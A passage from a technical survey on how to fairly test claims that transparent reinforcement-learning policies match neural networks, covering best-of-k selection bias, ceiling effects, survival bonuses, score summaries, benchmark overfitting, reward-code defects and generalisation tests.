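3. Keep the directions that produced the highest returns. For each, move M towards the better of the two versions, in proportion to the difference between their returns.
4. Divide the size of the move by the standard deviation of those returns, and repeat from step 2.

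The most successful versions also rescale each observation by its mean and standard deviation. The table compares ARS with the best deep method that Mania and colleagues list for each task.

| Task | Training steps | Linear policy (ARS) | Best deep method listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 1 million | 361 | about 120 (TRPO) |
| Hopper | 2 million | 3,306 | about 3,000 (SAC) |
| Walker | 5 million | 4,205 | about 3,500 (SAC) |
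| Ant | 10 million | 2,072 | about 2,500 (SAC) |
| Half-cheetah | 10 million | 5,024 | about 11,500 (SAC) |

The comparison favoured ARS in several ways. Mania and colleagues took the deep methods' scores from figures in other papers, but tuned ARS separately for each task on the same three seeds they used to score it. The hopper, walker and ant tasks also give a bonus for every step without a fall, and with this bonus ARS tended to find policies that stood still, so the researchers removed it during ARS training and restored it for evaluation. When they trained ARS with 100 new seeds, it succeeded about 70% of the time on most tasks but only 20% on walker.

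Mania and colleagues acknowledged these problems and asked whether episodes spent on tuning should count towards a method's training. In the abstract of the conference version, *Simple random search of static linear policies is competitive for reinforcement learning* (2018), they wrote that more rigorous evaluation shows that the usual assessment of performance on these benchmarks is "optimistic". One NeurIPS reviewer objected that they had customised their algorithm for individual problems, whereas the strength of more complex methods is their generality. Another took the results as a sign that the benchmark was a poor test.

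The study showed strong linear policies on some tasks and weak baselines on others. On swimmer, most of the gap came from the networks' discount factor. On half-cheetah, SAC already scored more than twice as high as ARS, whose best score across all settings and seeds was only 6,722. On hopper and walker, linear policies matched the deep methods of the time, so those scores did not require a large network.

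An earlier study suggests that the tasks were also too easy to show what networks add. In *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017) trained linear policies with a gradient method. These policies scored within 14% of published network results on five tasks and far higher on swimmer. The researchers then made the walker task harder by sometimes starting the robot on the ground. The linear policy learned to get up and move forward, but its gait was less efficient than the network's. They concluded that results on the standard tasks could not show which kind of policy is best.

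The study by Mania and colleagues is therefore good evidence that linear policies can control these simulated robots and that several published baselines were poor, but it only weakly supports the claim that linear policies match well-trained networks in general.

### Small networks and hand-written controllers

Policies of intermediate complexity can reveal a weak baseline. Rajeswaran and colleagues also trained a policy that passes the observations through a fixed layer of random sine functions and learns only the weights that follow. On half-cheetah it scored 6,620, against 4,149 for their linear policy and 4,800 for the published network. The linear policy therefore scored 14% below the published network but 37% below the sine-function policy, which was trained with the same method as the linear one.

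An ordinary network with one small hidden layer can serve the same purpose. If it matches the large network, the task doesn't need a complex policy, and a tree that matches it too is less surprising. If it beats the large network, the large one was probably badly trained. For distilled policies, researchers can also train a small network on the same examples as the tree. If both fall equally short of the teacher, the examples may be the cause, but if only the tree falls short, the cause is more likely its form.

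Comparing a learned policy with a hand-written controller shows how much the learning contributed. This is especially useful for programs written by language models, because an engineer with the same task description might write something just as good in an hour. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill found that their model's programs for robots were proportional controllers, a standard design that pushes harder the further a quantity is from its target. A proportional controller tuned by an engineer would be a natural baseline for these programs.

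*An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks* (2023) describes an even simpler controller for walking and running robots, which moves each joint in a fixed rhythm and ignores the robot's observations. It has only tens of parameters, which a standard search method tunes using the return of whole episodes. If this controller scores as well as both a tree and a network, their equal scores do not show that the tree has learned to respond to the robot's state as the network does.

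Mania and colleagues proposed avoiding trained baselines on at least one task, the linear quadratic regulator. In this classical control problem, the next state is a linear function of the current state and action, plus noise, and the cost is quadratic. When the dynamics are known, researchers can compute the optimal policy exactly and measure how far any learned policy falls short of it. However, the optimal policy is itself linear, so success on this task shows that a training method works but not that linear policies can replace networks elsewhere.

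## Keeping the choice of the best policy separate from its score

Most ways of making a transparent policy end by keeping the best of several attempts. DAgger and VIPER keep the student that scores highest on validation, a program search keeps its best program, and researchers who train networks often keep the best checkpoint. This is a sensible way to choose a policy, but it is a mistake to report the score used to choose it as its performance, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually high partly by luck.

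### How much the best of several scores overstates

Suppose that k policies are equally good and each plays one episode. Their scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The highest score is below μ + xσ only if all k scores are, which has probability Φ(x)ᵏ, where Φ(x) is the probability that a single standard normal draw falls below x. Differentiating this gives the density of the highest score. Its expected distance above the mean, in standard deviations, is therefore

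E_k = ∫ x · k Φ(x)ᵏ⁻¹ φ(x) dx,

where φ is the standard normal density and the integral runs over all x. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the general formula for any rank. The table applies it to scores whose standard deviation is 20% of the mean.

| Scores to choose from | E_k | Overstatement if each score is one episode | If each is a 10-episode average | If each is a 100-episode average |
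|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 11% | 4% | 1% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 23% | 7% | 2% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 31% | 10% | 3% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 37% | 12% | 4% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 50% | 16% | 5% |

In this example, 20 equally good policies are each scored on a single episode, and the highest score overstates performance by about 37%. If a program is scored this way and the network's score is an ordinary average, the two would look equal even if the program really earns 73% as much as the network.

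Real candidates differ in quality, which makes the bias smaller. If their true means have standard deviation τ, the winner's score overstates its true mean by E_k σ² / √(σ² + τ²) on average. With σ and τ both at 20%, the best of 20 scores about 53% above the average candidate. Half of that lead is luck, so the winner is still a better policy than the average candidate, but its score exaggerates how much better.

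Success rates have the same problem. If a search like Guo and colleagues' tested 200 landing programs on ten episodes each, and every program had a true success rate of 40%, about 11 would succeed in at least seven of their ten episodes. The 70% success rate of their best program is therefore good evidence only if it comes from episodes that were not used to choose it.

Patterson and colleagues point out that researchers can raise an algorithm's reported score just by trying more settings. If they do this for a baseline, they compare their own method with an inflated score. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) measured this bias for DQN on small control tasks, using 250 runs per setting to establish the true averages. It warns that with ten or fewer seeds, as is common, published results are often highly optimistic. *Let's Play Again*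 (2019) describes the same bias when researchers pick one Atari agent from many seeds by its mean score.

This bias can reverse the ranking of two methods. On the Atari 100k benchmark, the published scores for a method called CURL were the maximum over ten evaluations during training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored CURL's baseline, DER, the same way, it came out far above CURL's published results. The scores for another method, SUNRISE, were the maximum over eight settings for each game. Agarwal and colleagues gave DER a dummy setting that changed nothing and took the maximum over its values, which reproduced much of SUNRISE's reported improvement.

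### The Atari scores in *Code to Control*

Ahmed and colleagues tested their program-writing method on six Atari games, with three runs per game and 20 episodes per run. They score each run by "the best episode score within a run" and report the median of the three runs. Each program plays only one episode, so a run's score is the highest of 20 single-episode results, which biases it upward. Taking the median does not remove this bias, because all three runs' scores have it.

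The paper does not describe replaying the champion Atari programs. The +18 for Pong is therefore the result of one game, and the program's average could be lower.

Ahmed and colleagues report that 72% of the 360 episodes scored below the best program found so far in the same run. They conclude that revisions often make a program worse, so it is important to keep the best one. But luck alone would produce a similar figure. If all 20 programs in a run were equally good and no scores tied, episode i would be the best so far with probability 1/i. A run would then average about 3.6 new bests (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/20), and the other 16.4 episodes, or 82%, would score below the best so far. The observed 72% may be lower because of real improvement, tied scores or both.

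The best-scoring program appeared at a median of episode 5. If luck alone determined the scores, it would have appeared at about episode 10. Improvement may usually have stopped early, or later programs may only have equalled the best score. Replaying the programs would distinguish bad revisions from unlucky ones.

It is also unclear how Ahmed and colleagues scored PPO. Their general description of the evaluation gives the rule about the best episode, and the chart that includes PPO shows the "median best score over three seeds". If they applied the rule to PPO's training episodes, the bias may favour PPO. A Pong game lasted roughly 4,000 steps in their runs, so 20 million steps of training would contain about 5,000 games to choose from, compared with 20 for the programs. If they instead averaged PPO's score over episodes of the finished network, the bias favours the programs. Readers need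 to know which method they used to interpret the result that the programs beat PPO on Space Invaders, Asterix and Fishing Derby and lost on Pong, Breakout and Freeway.

The design does support a claim that the search quickly finds programs capable of high scores. On Pong, one revision raised the score from −8 to +18, and luck is unlikely to explain the rise because the new code corrected a visible fault. The other methods based on language models scored between −19 and −17, and that gap of at least 35 points is also hard to attribute to luck. However, the design does not show that the programs' average return matches PPO's, even on the three games where they scored higher.

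The evidence for Flappy Bird is better because it includes scores that played no part in choosing the programs. Ahmed and colleagues replayed those champions under eight changes to the game's physics or layout, and under four of them all three survived the full 20,000 steps without modification.

Replaying the Atari champions would be easy. A finished program needs no language model and chooses an action in about 11 microseconds, so its decisions for a 4,000-step game take about a twentieth of a second. But the replays would have to vary. An Atari emulator is deterministic, so a fixed program repeats the same game exactly unless the researchers add randomness. Without it, the program's score would look perfectly reliable even if the search had selected a program that suits only that sequence of events.

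### Selecting on one set of episodes and scoring on another

The remedy is to choose the policy with one set of data and measure it with another:

1. Decide beforehand how many attempts each side gets. Count every training run, program revision, tree size, setting and checkpoint that could be chosen.
2. Play every candidate on a set of selection episodes and keep the best.
3. Play the winner on fresh episodes, with start states that the selection did not use. If the winner is a training method or a setting, train it again with fresh seeds.
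4. Do the same for the black-box side.
5. Compute the interval and apply the margin to the fresh scores only. Publish the number of discarded candidates and their scores.

If the winning policy scores poorly on the fresh episodes and the researchers switch to the runner-up, they have used those episodes to choose a policy and need a new set to score it. With 100 fresh episodes and a standard deviation of 20% of the mean, the 90% confidence interval for one policy's average score is about ±3% of the mean.

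Giving both sides the same number of attempts matters because more attempts also tend to produce a winner that is truly better. But equal attempts do not cancel the bias from picking the highest score, which only a retest removes. If a program's episode scores vary by 20% and a network's by 5%, the best score from 20 attempts overstates the program's performance by 37% and the network's by 9%.

Kohler and colleagues followed part of this procedure in their 2025 comparison of distilled policies. They produced about 40,000 policies, kept the best of each class on each task, and ran it again for 100 new episodes. They compare this to choosing a classifier by its validation score and reporting its test score. About 35,000 of the policies were for eight classic control tasks, or roughly 290 for each combination of task, policy type and size. If episode scores varied by 20%, the top score among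 290 equally good policies would be nearly 6% too high, even with each policy averaged over 100 episodes. That error would be more than half of a 10% margin, and the retest avoids it. They also released the measurements of all the policies, so readers can inspect the discarded ones.

Their study is only a partial model for a parity claim because the two sides did not get equal attempts. The researchers took the teacher networks from a public collection instead of training their own. On the classic control tasks, they repeated each distillation procedure 50 times, so the transparent side had many more chances to produce an exceptional policy. The retest measures only the chosen policies, so it doesn't show how good a distilled policy usually is.

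In *RLDiscover*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) retested training algorithms that a language model had evolved. On nine tasks with variants of PPO and DQN, they trained each winning algorithm again and reported only the new score. The new score was lower than the selection score on seven tasks, by 0.001 to 0.071 on a scale where 1 is the top of the task's range, and higher on two. Most retests used the same three seed numbers as the other full-length evaluations, so fresh seeds would have been a stricter check.

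A retest with too few seeds can also make a policy look worse than it is, by bad luck. Li and colleagues first tested their winning mountain-car policy on three seeds, where it failed twice and scored −178.6. On ten seeds, it averaged −144.9 and reached the goal eight times.

Patterson and colleagues recommend selecting the best candidate and then retesting it as a reasonable starting point, but note two drawbacks. The selection runs do not contribute to the final estimate, and the procedure ignores the chance that the selection missed the best candidate. A narrow interval around the winner's score can therefore lie well below what the method could achieve with perfect tuning. For a parity claim, underestimating the black-box method is riskier than underestimating the transparent one, because it makes the baseline too weak.

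They suggest resampling the runs of every setting many times, picking the highest average each time, and reporting the mean and spread of these maxima. This shows how unstable the selection is, but each maximum is still biased upward. Scoring each selected setting on the runs left out of that resample would avoid this bias.

### The policy to deploy and the method on average

People who plan to use only one policy can train a hundred and discard ninety-nine, as long as they retest the one they keep. But a claim about a training method must be based on all the runs, including the failed ones.

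The best of several runs can perform much better than a typical run. Only 20% of Mania and colleagues' runs with new seeds succeeded on the walker task, but the chance of at least one success in 20 such runs is about 99% (1 − 0.8²⁰).

A comparison meant to decide which policy to deploy should use the best black-box policy as well as the best transparent one. In *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026) trained PPO 30 times on each of seven control tasks. They compared ways of choosing which network to keep, including keeping the last one and keeping the one that did best on five separate validation episodes run during training. They then measured the true returns on 500 start states not used in validation. Validation added about 20% to the resources needed for training and chose a better network than the last one in about two thirds of comparisons.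 A study that keeps the best program but the last network therefore puts the network at a disadvantage.

Agarwal and colleagues argue that running a method N times and keeping the best result is a different algorithm from the method itself. This is their reply to some researchers who defend reporting the best of N runs by saying that a practitioner would do the same. A researcher who carries out N runs has run this larger algorithm only once, and needs to repeat the whole process to learn how well it performs on average.

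Ahmed and colleagues repeated their whole search three times per game. If they replayed the best program from each search on 100 fresh episodes, the three averages would estimate how well a program chosen by a 20-episode search typically scores. But with only three searches, the 90% interval for that estimate would extend about 1.7 standard deviations to either side. If the standard deviation between searches were 20% of the mean, the interval would be about ±34%, which is too wide to establish parity within a 10% margin unless the programs scored well above PPO.

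## Choosing tasks and scores that can reveal a difference

Equal scores support the claim that a transparent policy matches a black-box one only if a worse policy would have scored lower. Medical statisticians use the term "assay sensitivity" for a trial's ability to distinguish a working drug from a sugar pill. Without it, equal results for two drugs mean little. Many standard reinforcement learning tasks lack this sensitivity because scores soon reach a maximum or a policy that does almost nothing already earns much of the reward.

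### Scores that reach their maximum

A task has a ceiling effect when policies of different quality all reach its top score. Cart pole, with its limit of 500 steps, is a clear example. Suppose a tree drops the pole once in 10,000 steps on average and a network once in 100,000. If the chance of failure at each step is h and the episode stops after N steps, the mean return is

(1 − (1 − h)ᴺ) / h.

| Step limit | Tree's mean return | Network's mean return | Tree's loss |
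|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 488 | 499 | 2% |
| 10,000 | 6,321 | 9,516 | 34% |
| None | 10,000 | 100,000 | 90% |

With the usual limit, the tree is well within a 10% margin even though it fails ten times as often. Real trees may behave like this one, since the calculation gives it a standard deviation of 63 and Ringer and Tokic's cart-pole tree scored 488 ± 59.

Ahmed and colleagues report two scores that could not have been higher. Their controller for inverted pendulum, a task similar to cart pole, scored 1,000, the maximum. Their Flappy Bird program scored 311, but pipes arrive at a fixed rate and the evaluation stopped after 20,000 steps, so any policy that survived to the end would have scored the same. They note that the step limit capped this score and use survival as their main measure.

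When two policies both reach the maximum score, they perform equally well for someone whose task ends at the same limit. To support any broader claim, researchers should raise the limit, count the steps until failure, or make the task harder. They can also test the task by scoring a deliberately damaged policy, such as the network with 5% of its actions replaced by random ones. If the damaged policy scores as well as the original, the task cannot detect damage of that size.

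### High returns for standing still

Testing a policy that does nothing helps show how much of the reward is easy to earn. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) reports average rewards of 1,821 for an agent that never acts, 4,530 for PPO and 5,584 for the distilled tree. Doing nothing earns 40% of PPO's reward, so a policy that kept 90% of PPO's reward would keep only 83% of PPO's lead over doing nothing. The tree beat PPO on average, though in one scenario it briefly loaded a power line to more than 1.2 times its limit.

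Several simulated robots earn a bonus for each step without a fall, and Mania and colleagues found with their linear policies that this bonus can reward standing still. Ahmed and colleagues measured how far their robots moved. The last column of the table gives the score of Ringer and Tokic's teacher network for each robot on which they trained a tree.

| Robot | Bonus for staying up | Return | Distance moved | Teacher network's return |
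|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | No | 3,959 | 212.55 m | 8,898 (SAC) |
| Swimmer | No | 321 | 12.83 m | 355 (TD3) |
| Walker | Yes | 1,389 | 3.12 m | 3,917 (SAC) |
| Hopper | Yes | 1,155 | 1.46 m | – |
| Humanoid | Yes | 473 | −0.44 m | – |

The walker earns 1 point per step for staying up, plus its forward speed in metres per second, minus a small penalty for effort. Each step lasts 0.008 seconds, so a walker that moves 3.12 m in 1,000 steps averages 0.39 metres per second and earns about 390 points for speed. The other 1,000 points come from not falling over. The hopper's return divides similarly.

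The humanoid's median displacement was 0.44 m backwards. It collected 512 points of survival bonus, more than its total return of 472.92. At the standard rate of 5 points per step, that is about 102 of a possible 1,000 steps, so it probably fell over within two seconds.

Ahmed and colleagues disclose all of this and warn that returns on these tasks may not reflect locomotion. The controllers did move forward on half-cheetah and swimmer, which have no survival bonus.

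Ahmed and colleagues also leave the usual baselines, PPO, SAC and TD3, out of their comparison on the MuJoCo tasks. They compare their controllers with two systems that plan with a simulator written by a language model, a planner that uses the true simulator, and published scores for CQL, a deep method that learns from recorded data. Their controllers beat CQL on all ten tasks, but on the four-legged ant they scored 1,004 to CQL's 998, and an ant that stands still for 1,000 steps earns about 1,000.

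The controllers earned 90% of the return of Ringer and Tokic's teachers on swimmer, 44% on half-cheetah and 35% on the walker. The two studies may have used slightly different versions of the tasks, but that is unlikely to explain such large gaps on half-cheetah and the walker. The results show that the method can make some robots move, but not whether it matches deep reinforcement learning at locomotion.

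The survival bonus also inflates the score of Ringer and Tokic's own walker tree. The tree earned 46% of its teacher's return, but its gain over a robot that stands still for the whole episode was only 28% of the teacher's gain.

### Forty thousand distilled policies

Kohler and colleagues' 2025 comparison provides the broadest evidence on which tasks allow transparent policies to match black-box ones. They distilled networks into 15 types of policy: a linear policy, ordinary and oblique trees with 4 to 128 nodes, and small networks with two layers of 2 to 16 units. They scaled returns so that random play scores 0 and the teacher, the network being distilled, scores 1.

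| Tasks | Repetitions of each procedure | Policies produced | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 classic control tasks | 50 | About 35,000 | Students almost always matched the teacher |
| 4 MuJoCo robots | 10 | About 5,000 | Students fell short on average |
| 4 Atari games with lists of objects | 5 | About 400 | Students fell short on average |

Parity was therefore most common on the tasks where a difference is hardest to detect. Most of the classic control tasks have few inputs, and several have a maximum score that is easy to reach.

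The averages for the harder tasks combine all the policy types, from four-node trees to small networks, so they do not show that every type failed. Some fairly readable policies reached Kohler and colleagues' threshold for "solved" on Pong and half-cheetah. No policy reached it on Seaquest, a submarine game with 180 input numbers and 18 actions. Because the small networks also failed on Seaquest, the cause may be the size limit or the training examples rather than the readable form.

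No type of policy was best on every task. Small networks tended to keep the most return on classic control tasks, and trees tended to do so on the Atari games. Kohler and colleagues also weighed return against readability, which they measured without human readers. On that comparison, a small network was best on the spacecraft-landing task and a tree was best on Pong. Evidence that trees match networks on one task is therefore weak evidence that they do so on another, or that linear policies would.

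All 50 repetitions copied the same one or two networks per task, taken from a public collection, so they measure only how reliably distillation copies those networks.

The thresholds for "solved" also depended partly on judgement. Kohler and colleagues started from the task library's values and changed some they found too strict. They lowered the hopper threshold from 3,800 to 2,000, noting that the collection's PPO network scored only 2,200. For the Atari games, they used the lower of a DQN network's score and a human's. Their half-cheetah threshold of 3,000 is about a third of what Ringer and Tokic's SAC network earned. The printed thresholds for the two mountain-car tasks appear to be swapped, since the ordinary version's is 90 but its returns are always negative.

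Different thresholds can reverse a verdict, as two of Ringer and Tokic's trees show.

| Task | Tree's return | By Ringer and Tokic's threshold | By Kohler and colleagues' threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −207 | Not solved (−200) | Solved (−400) |
| Walker | 1,815 | Solved (1,500) | Not solved (2,000) |

### What averages over tasks hide

Studies with many tasks usually convert each return to a normalised score like the one used earlier (0 for random play, 1 for a reference policy), then combine the scores into one number. The usual reference for Atari is a human player, but a study claiming parity should use the black-box policy.

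Agarwal and colleagues compare several ways of summarising such scores. One very high score can dominate the mean, and two of the Atari methods they examined scored more than 50 times the human level on a single game, James Bond. The median has the opposite fault, because a method can score zero on nearly half the tasks without changing it. Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the scores from all runs on all tasks.

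They also propose the optimality gap, the average amount by which scores fall short of a target such as 1. Scores above the target count as equal to it, so a very good result on one task cannot make up for a bad one on another.

Ringer and Tokic's ten tasks show how much these choices matter. With approximate scores for random play (about −1,200 on pendulum, for example, and 0 on the robots), their unpruned trees have these normalised scores:

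- 1.24 on the discrete landing task, where the teacher was weak
- between 0.94 and 1.00 on seven other tasks
- 0.56 on half-cheetah
- 0.46 on the walker

The table summarises the ten scores. Its last column shows what would happen if the half-cheetah and walker trees were useless and scored 0.

| Summary | Actual scores | If both robot trees scored 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Interquartile mean | 0.98 | 0.98 |
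| Mean | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Optimality gap (lower is better) | 0.11 | 0.21 |

The trees would seem to match their teachers within 2% by the median or the interquartile mean, even if two of them did nothing useful. The mean would reflect these failures, but the landing task's weak teacher raises it slightly. Adding easy tasks would bring all three summaries closer to parity without any change to the trees.

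A performance profile keeps more of the information. For each score τ, it gives the share of runs that scored higher:

F(τ) = (1/M) Σₘ (1/N) Σₙ 1[xₘₙ > τ],

where xₘₙ is the normalised score of run n on task m, M is the number of tasks, N is the number of runs per task, and 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. With one average score for each of the ten trees, F(0.5) is 0.9, F(0.9) is 0.8 and F(0.95) is 0.7. A reader can see at once that two trees in ten fall below 90% of their teachers' level. The profile still doesn't identify the tasks, so a parity study needs to publish the score for each task as well.

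### How a field fits its methods to a few tasks

Keeping the best of many policies inflates its score, as described in the previous section, and a similar selection effect occurs across a whole field. Researchers try ideas on familiar tasks, publish the ones that work and build on each other's settings. After some years, the surviving methods suit those tasks particularly well, even if every study retested its winner properly. Testing on new episodes of the same tasks cannot correct for this, because the field has adapted to the tasks themselves.

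Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, warns of this kind of overfitting and uses the Atari games as his main example. Early researchers tuned their methods on five games and evaluated them on others, but many studies now tune and test on the same games. Studies also save compute by using only some of the games, and they choose different subsets. Castro compared DQN with Rainbow, an improved version of it, on several subsets and found that the ranking could change dramatically from one subset to another.

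The same game can be a different task depending on the software settings. In games with multiple lives, two of the software libraries Castro examined end the training episode by default when the player loses a life, while two others continue until the game is over. This setting greatly affected the score in his experiments with DQN. A researcher who runs a program in one library and takes the network's score from a paper that used another may be comparing policies on different tasks.

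The same process can affect transparent policies, because many studies test them on cart pole, mountain car, the landing task, Pong and half-cheetah. A method that failed on all of these tasks would probably not have been published. Success on them is therefore weaker evidence than success on a task that was not used to develop the method.

Castro recommends tuning and evaluating on separate tasks, and analyzing individual games instead of totals. He prefers benchmarks that are well understood, diverse, easy to extend, and designed by people outside reinforcement learning. He thinks Atari meets these criteria, even though many researchers consider it saturated. Professional designers made its roughly 60 games for human players, and many of the games have extra difficulty modes. The emulator has no randomness of its own, but researchers can add some by making it randomly repeat the previous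 action.

In a parity study, researchers could develop their method on familiar tasks, freeze every setting and prompt, and then test the method on modified or newly generated tasks. When language models write the programs, this would also reduce the advantage they get from prior knowledge of the tasks.

### Tasks with a known best policy

Even on a hard new task, a tree and a network can score equally because both are poor. Researchers can check for this if they know the best possible score. That score is known for the linear quadratic regulator described earlier, but the task inherently favours linear policies.

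Ibrahim, Ouerdane and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning via Stochastic Converse Optimality*, generate harder tasks by working backwards. Instead of fixing a system and searching for its best policy, they fix the lowest achievable cost and construct a system to fit it:

1. Choose a cost per step, sᵀQs + aᵀRa, which penalises distance from a target state and large actions. Choose the lowest achievable total cost from each state, V*(s) = sᵀPs + b, where b accounts for noise.
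2. Let the next state be f(s) + g(s)a + noise. Choose g, which determines how actions affect the state, and leave f, the system's own motion, open.
3. Find an f for which V* satisfies the Bellman equation, which says that the lowest cost from a state equals the cost of the best action now plus the discounted lowest cost from the next state. This reduces to sᵀ(P − Q)s = f(s)ᵀH(s)f(s), where H(s) = γ(P⁻¹ + γg(s)R⁻¹g(s)ᵀ)⁻¹.
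4. Many choices of f satisfy this equation. Ibrahim and colleagues pick one that includes rotations whose angles depend on the state, which makes the motion nonlinear.
5. The best action is then a* = −γ(R + γg(s)ᵀPg(s))⁻¹g(s)ᵀPf(s).

In an example with a single number as the state, P = 2, Q = R = g = 1, γ = 0.9 and no noise, H is 0.643 and f(s) = 1.247s satisfies the equation. Without any action, the state grows by about a quarter per step. The best action is −0.802s, which shrinks the state to 0.445s. Starting from s = 1, the current cost is 1 + 0.643 = 1.643 and the discounted future cost is 0.357. They add up to 2, the chosen value of P.

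Ibrahim and colleagues trained five standard algorithms on a simulated arm with several joints and on a vehicle that responds to commands with a delay. Even the best algorithm's average cost was about 60 times the optimum on the arm with varied starting states (TD3), about 66 times on the arm with a fixed start (PPO), and about 17 times on the vehicle (PPO). A tree that matched the best network on any of these tasks would have been a very poor policy, and comparing their returns would not have shown this. Limited training may explain part of the gap from the optimum, and on the vehicle PPO and A2C trained for many more steps than the other algorithms.

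These tasks have quadratic costs, Gaussian noise and actions that enter the system linearly, so strong results on them may not carry over to other problems. *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (Ouerdane, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) relaxes some of these limits. It constructs tasks whose best policy can switch abruptly between actions, and others in which the agent sees only part of the state. Abrupt switches should suit decision trees better than smooth control does, so comparing trees on tasks of each type could show whether their form lowers their return.

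A generator can also supply as many tasks as a study needs. Ouerdane and colleagues describe an experiment with 160 generated tasks, 80 for each of two versions of PPO that differed only in their optimiser. The optimiser affected how much performance varied from task to task. A parity study with this design could treat its tasks as a random sample and compute an interval for new tasks of the same kind, which a fixed set of ten familiar tasks does not allow.

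### Checking that the reward works as intended

A programming error can also make a score misleading. In *Silent Reward and Environment Defects in EV Charging Simulation Benchmarks*, Moumni, Alaoui and Kiouach (2026) audited their own simulation, in which agents assign electric cars to charging stations. They found five defects that had not crashed the program and had left the results looking plausible.

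One defect matters directly for comparisons between simple and neural policies because it made the two kinds of agent learn from different rewards. The reward included a penalty for long detours. For the neural agents, the code scaled the distance to between 0 and 1, then divided it by 10,000 when computing the reward at the end of a charging trip. This left the penalty at no more than a ten-thousandth of its intended size. A simpler agent that stored its values in a table received the distance in metres and kept the full penalty.

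Another defect inflated the count of rejected cars. The program counted a waiting car again every second, so one configuration recorded 9,402 rejections per episode with only 75 cars.

A third problem undermined the pairing of runs by random seed. The agents and the simulated stations drew from the same stream of random numbers, so agents that drew more numbers faced different station failures under the same seed. The same could happen when a network that samples its actions at random is paired with a tree that doesn't.

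Moumni and colleagues turned their findings into eight checks, including giving the simulator its own random numbers, confirming the units of every reward input, and making sure that all agents pursue the same objective. When they later rebuilt their benchmark, the checklist helped them find two new defects but did not cover three others. As a further check, researchers can record each part of the reward separately, along with physical quantities such as distance travelled and number of falls.

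## Testing claims that transparent policies cope better with new conditions

Some researchers also argue that programs cope better than neural networks when conditions change, which could justify accepting a lower return on the original task. Testing this requires conditions that were absent from training. Fresh episodes with new start states are enough to score a selected policy fairly, but they come from the same task, so they cannot show whether the policy works only on that task.

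### How an agent overfits its environment

An agent overfits its environment when it relies on a regularity that holds in training but is not part of the task. In Pong, the computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle towards the height of the ball, so the paddle's position shows roughly where the ball is. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, describe how both networks and symbolic policies learn to rely on the opponent's paddle. The agents' scores in ordinary Pong do not show this reliance. If the opponent stands still while the ball travels towards the agent, the game is no harder, but the agents play worse.

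Researchers documented the general problem in 2018 and 2019. Blüml and colleagues recount that early studies tested DQN agents on harder versions of their training games, changed the backgrounds of Atari games, and automatically generated new levels so that training and test levels differed. But a low score on a harder version is ambiguous, because the agent may have learned the right skill and scored lower only because the task was more difficult.

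Blüml and colleagues therefore built HackAtari, a collection of more than 224 variations on 33 Atari games, most of them simplifications. In Freeway, for example, a chicken has to cross a road, and in one variation all the cars have stopped. About 130 people practised one of 15 games, then played the original and a variation for 15 minutes each. They scored higher on the variation than on the original in 13 games and lower in two. IMPALA, the most robust of the pixel-based networks, scored less than half as much on the variation as on the original in 10 of the 15.

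Decision trees did better, losing less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games. Part of this advantage arose because the trees received lists of objects, so a change of colour could not affect them. Colour changes also had little effect on networks with object-based inputs. When the gameplay changed, the trees often failed too. Most agents had already done badly on these 15 variations, so the results show that large drops occur but not how common they are.

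A smaller drop does not imply a better score. Across a larger set of variations, IMPALA's average stayed above the level of expert human players despite its losses. Let T and B be the mean returns of the transparent and black-box policies. The difference between their drops is

(B_train − B_test) − (T_train − T_test) = (B_train − T_train) + (T_test − B_test).

The first term on the right is the network's lead in training, so a transparent policy can have the smaller drop simply because it scored lower in training. Someone choosing a policy for the new conditions needs the second term, the difference in test scores.

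As with episodes, the conditions used to choose a policy should be separate from those used to score it. A sound study therefore needs separate sets of conditions for training, selection and final scoring.

### Car racing and the reward for speed

The best-known evidence that programs generalise better than neural networks comes from car racing, grid worlds and parking. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, re-examined all three to find out whether the networks had failed because of an inherent limitation or because of how researchers had trained them.

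The racing claim began with *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Its method, NDPS, is the network-guided program search mentioned earlier. The program reads a simulated car's sensors and sets its steering and acceleration. It switches between PID controllers, standard formulas that correct an error based on its current size, accumulated past and rate of change. The programs took 13% and 45% longer per lap than the networks on the two training tracks, but they finished on four unseen tracks where the networks crashed.

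In *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Le and colleagues (2019) followed up with 25 runs per method on each of five tracks. Their method, PROPEL, repeatedly improves a program by adding a network's corrections to it, then distils the result back into a program. They tested policies from each track on the other four, giving 20 pairs of training and test tracks. In the median run, programs finished the test track in 10 pairs and networks in 2.

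That comparison mixes failure to learn with failure to transfer. On two of the tracks, 68% and 92% of the networks trained there crashed on that same track, so the median network was very unlikely to finish on a different one. Excluding the eight pairs that train on those two tracks, programs finished in 5 of the remaining 12 pairs and networks in 2. The networks were faster in both of those 2, taking 92 seconds against 102 in one and 91 against 201 in the other. PROPEL also started from a hand-written controller that could already complete all five tracks slowly, while the networks had no such start.

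Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the 2018 programs transferred because they drove more slowly. The networks had trained on the reward

β V cos θ − |V sin θ| − V|d|,

with β = 1. V is the car's speed, θ the angle between its heading and the track, and d its distance from the centre line. The first term rewards progress along the track, and the others penalise sideways movement and distance from the centre. Rajabpour and colleagues halved β to 0.5. Suppose the car is on the centre line but points 30 degrees off course. With β = 1, each unit of speed earns 0.87 − 0.50 = 0.37, so driving faster pays. With β = 0.5, it earns 0.43 − 0.50 = −0.07, so slowing down pays.

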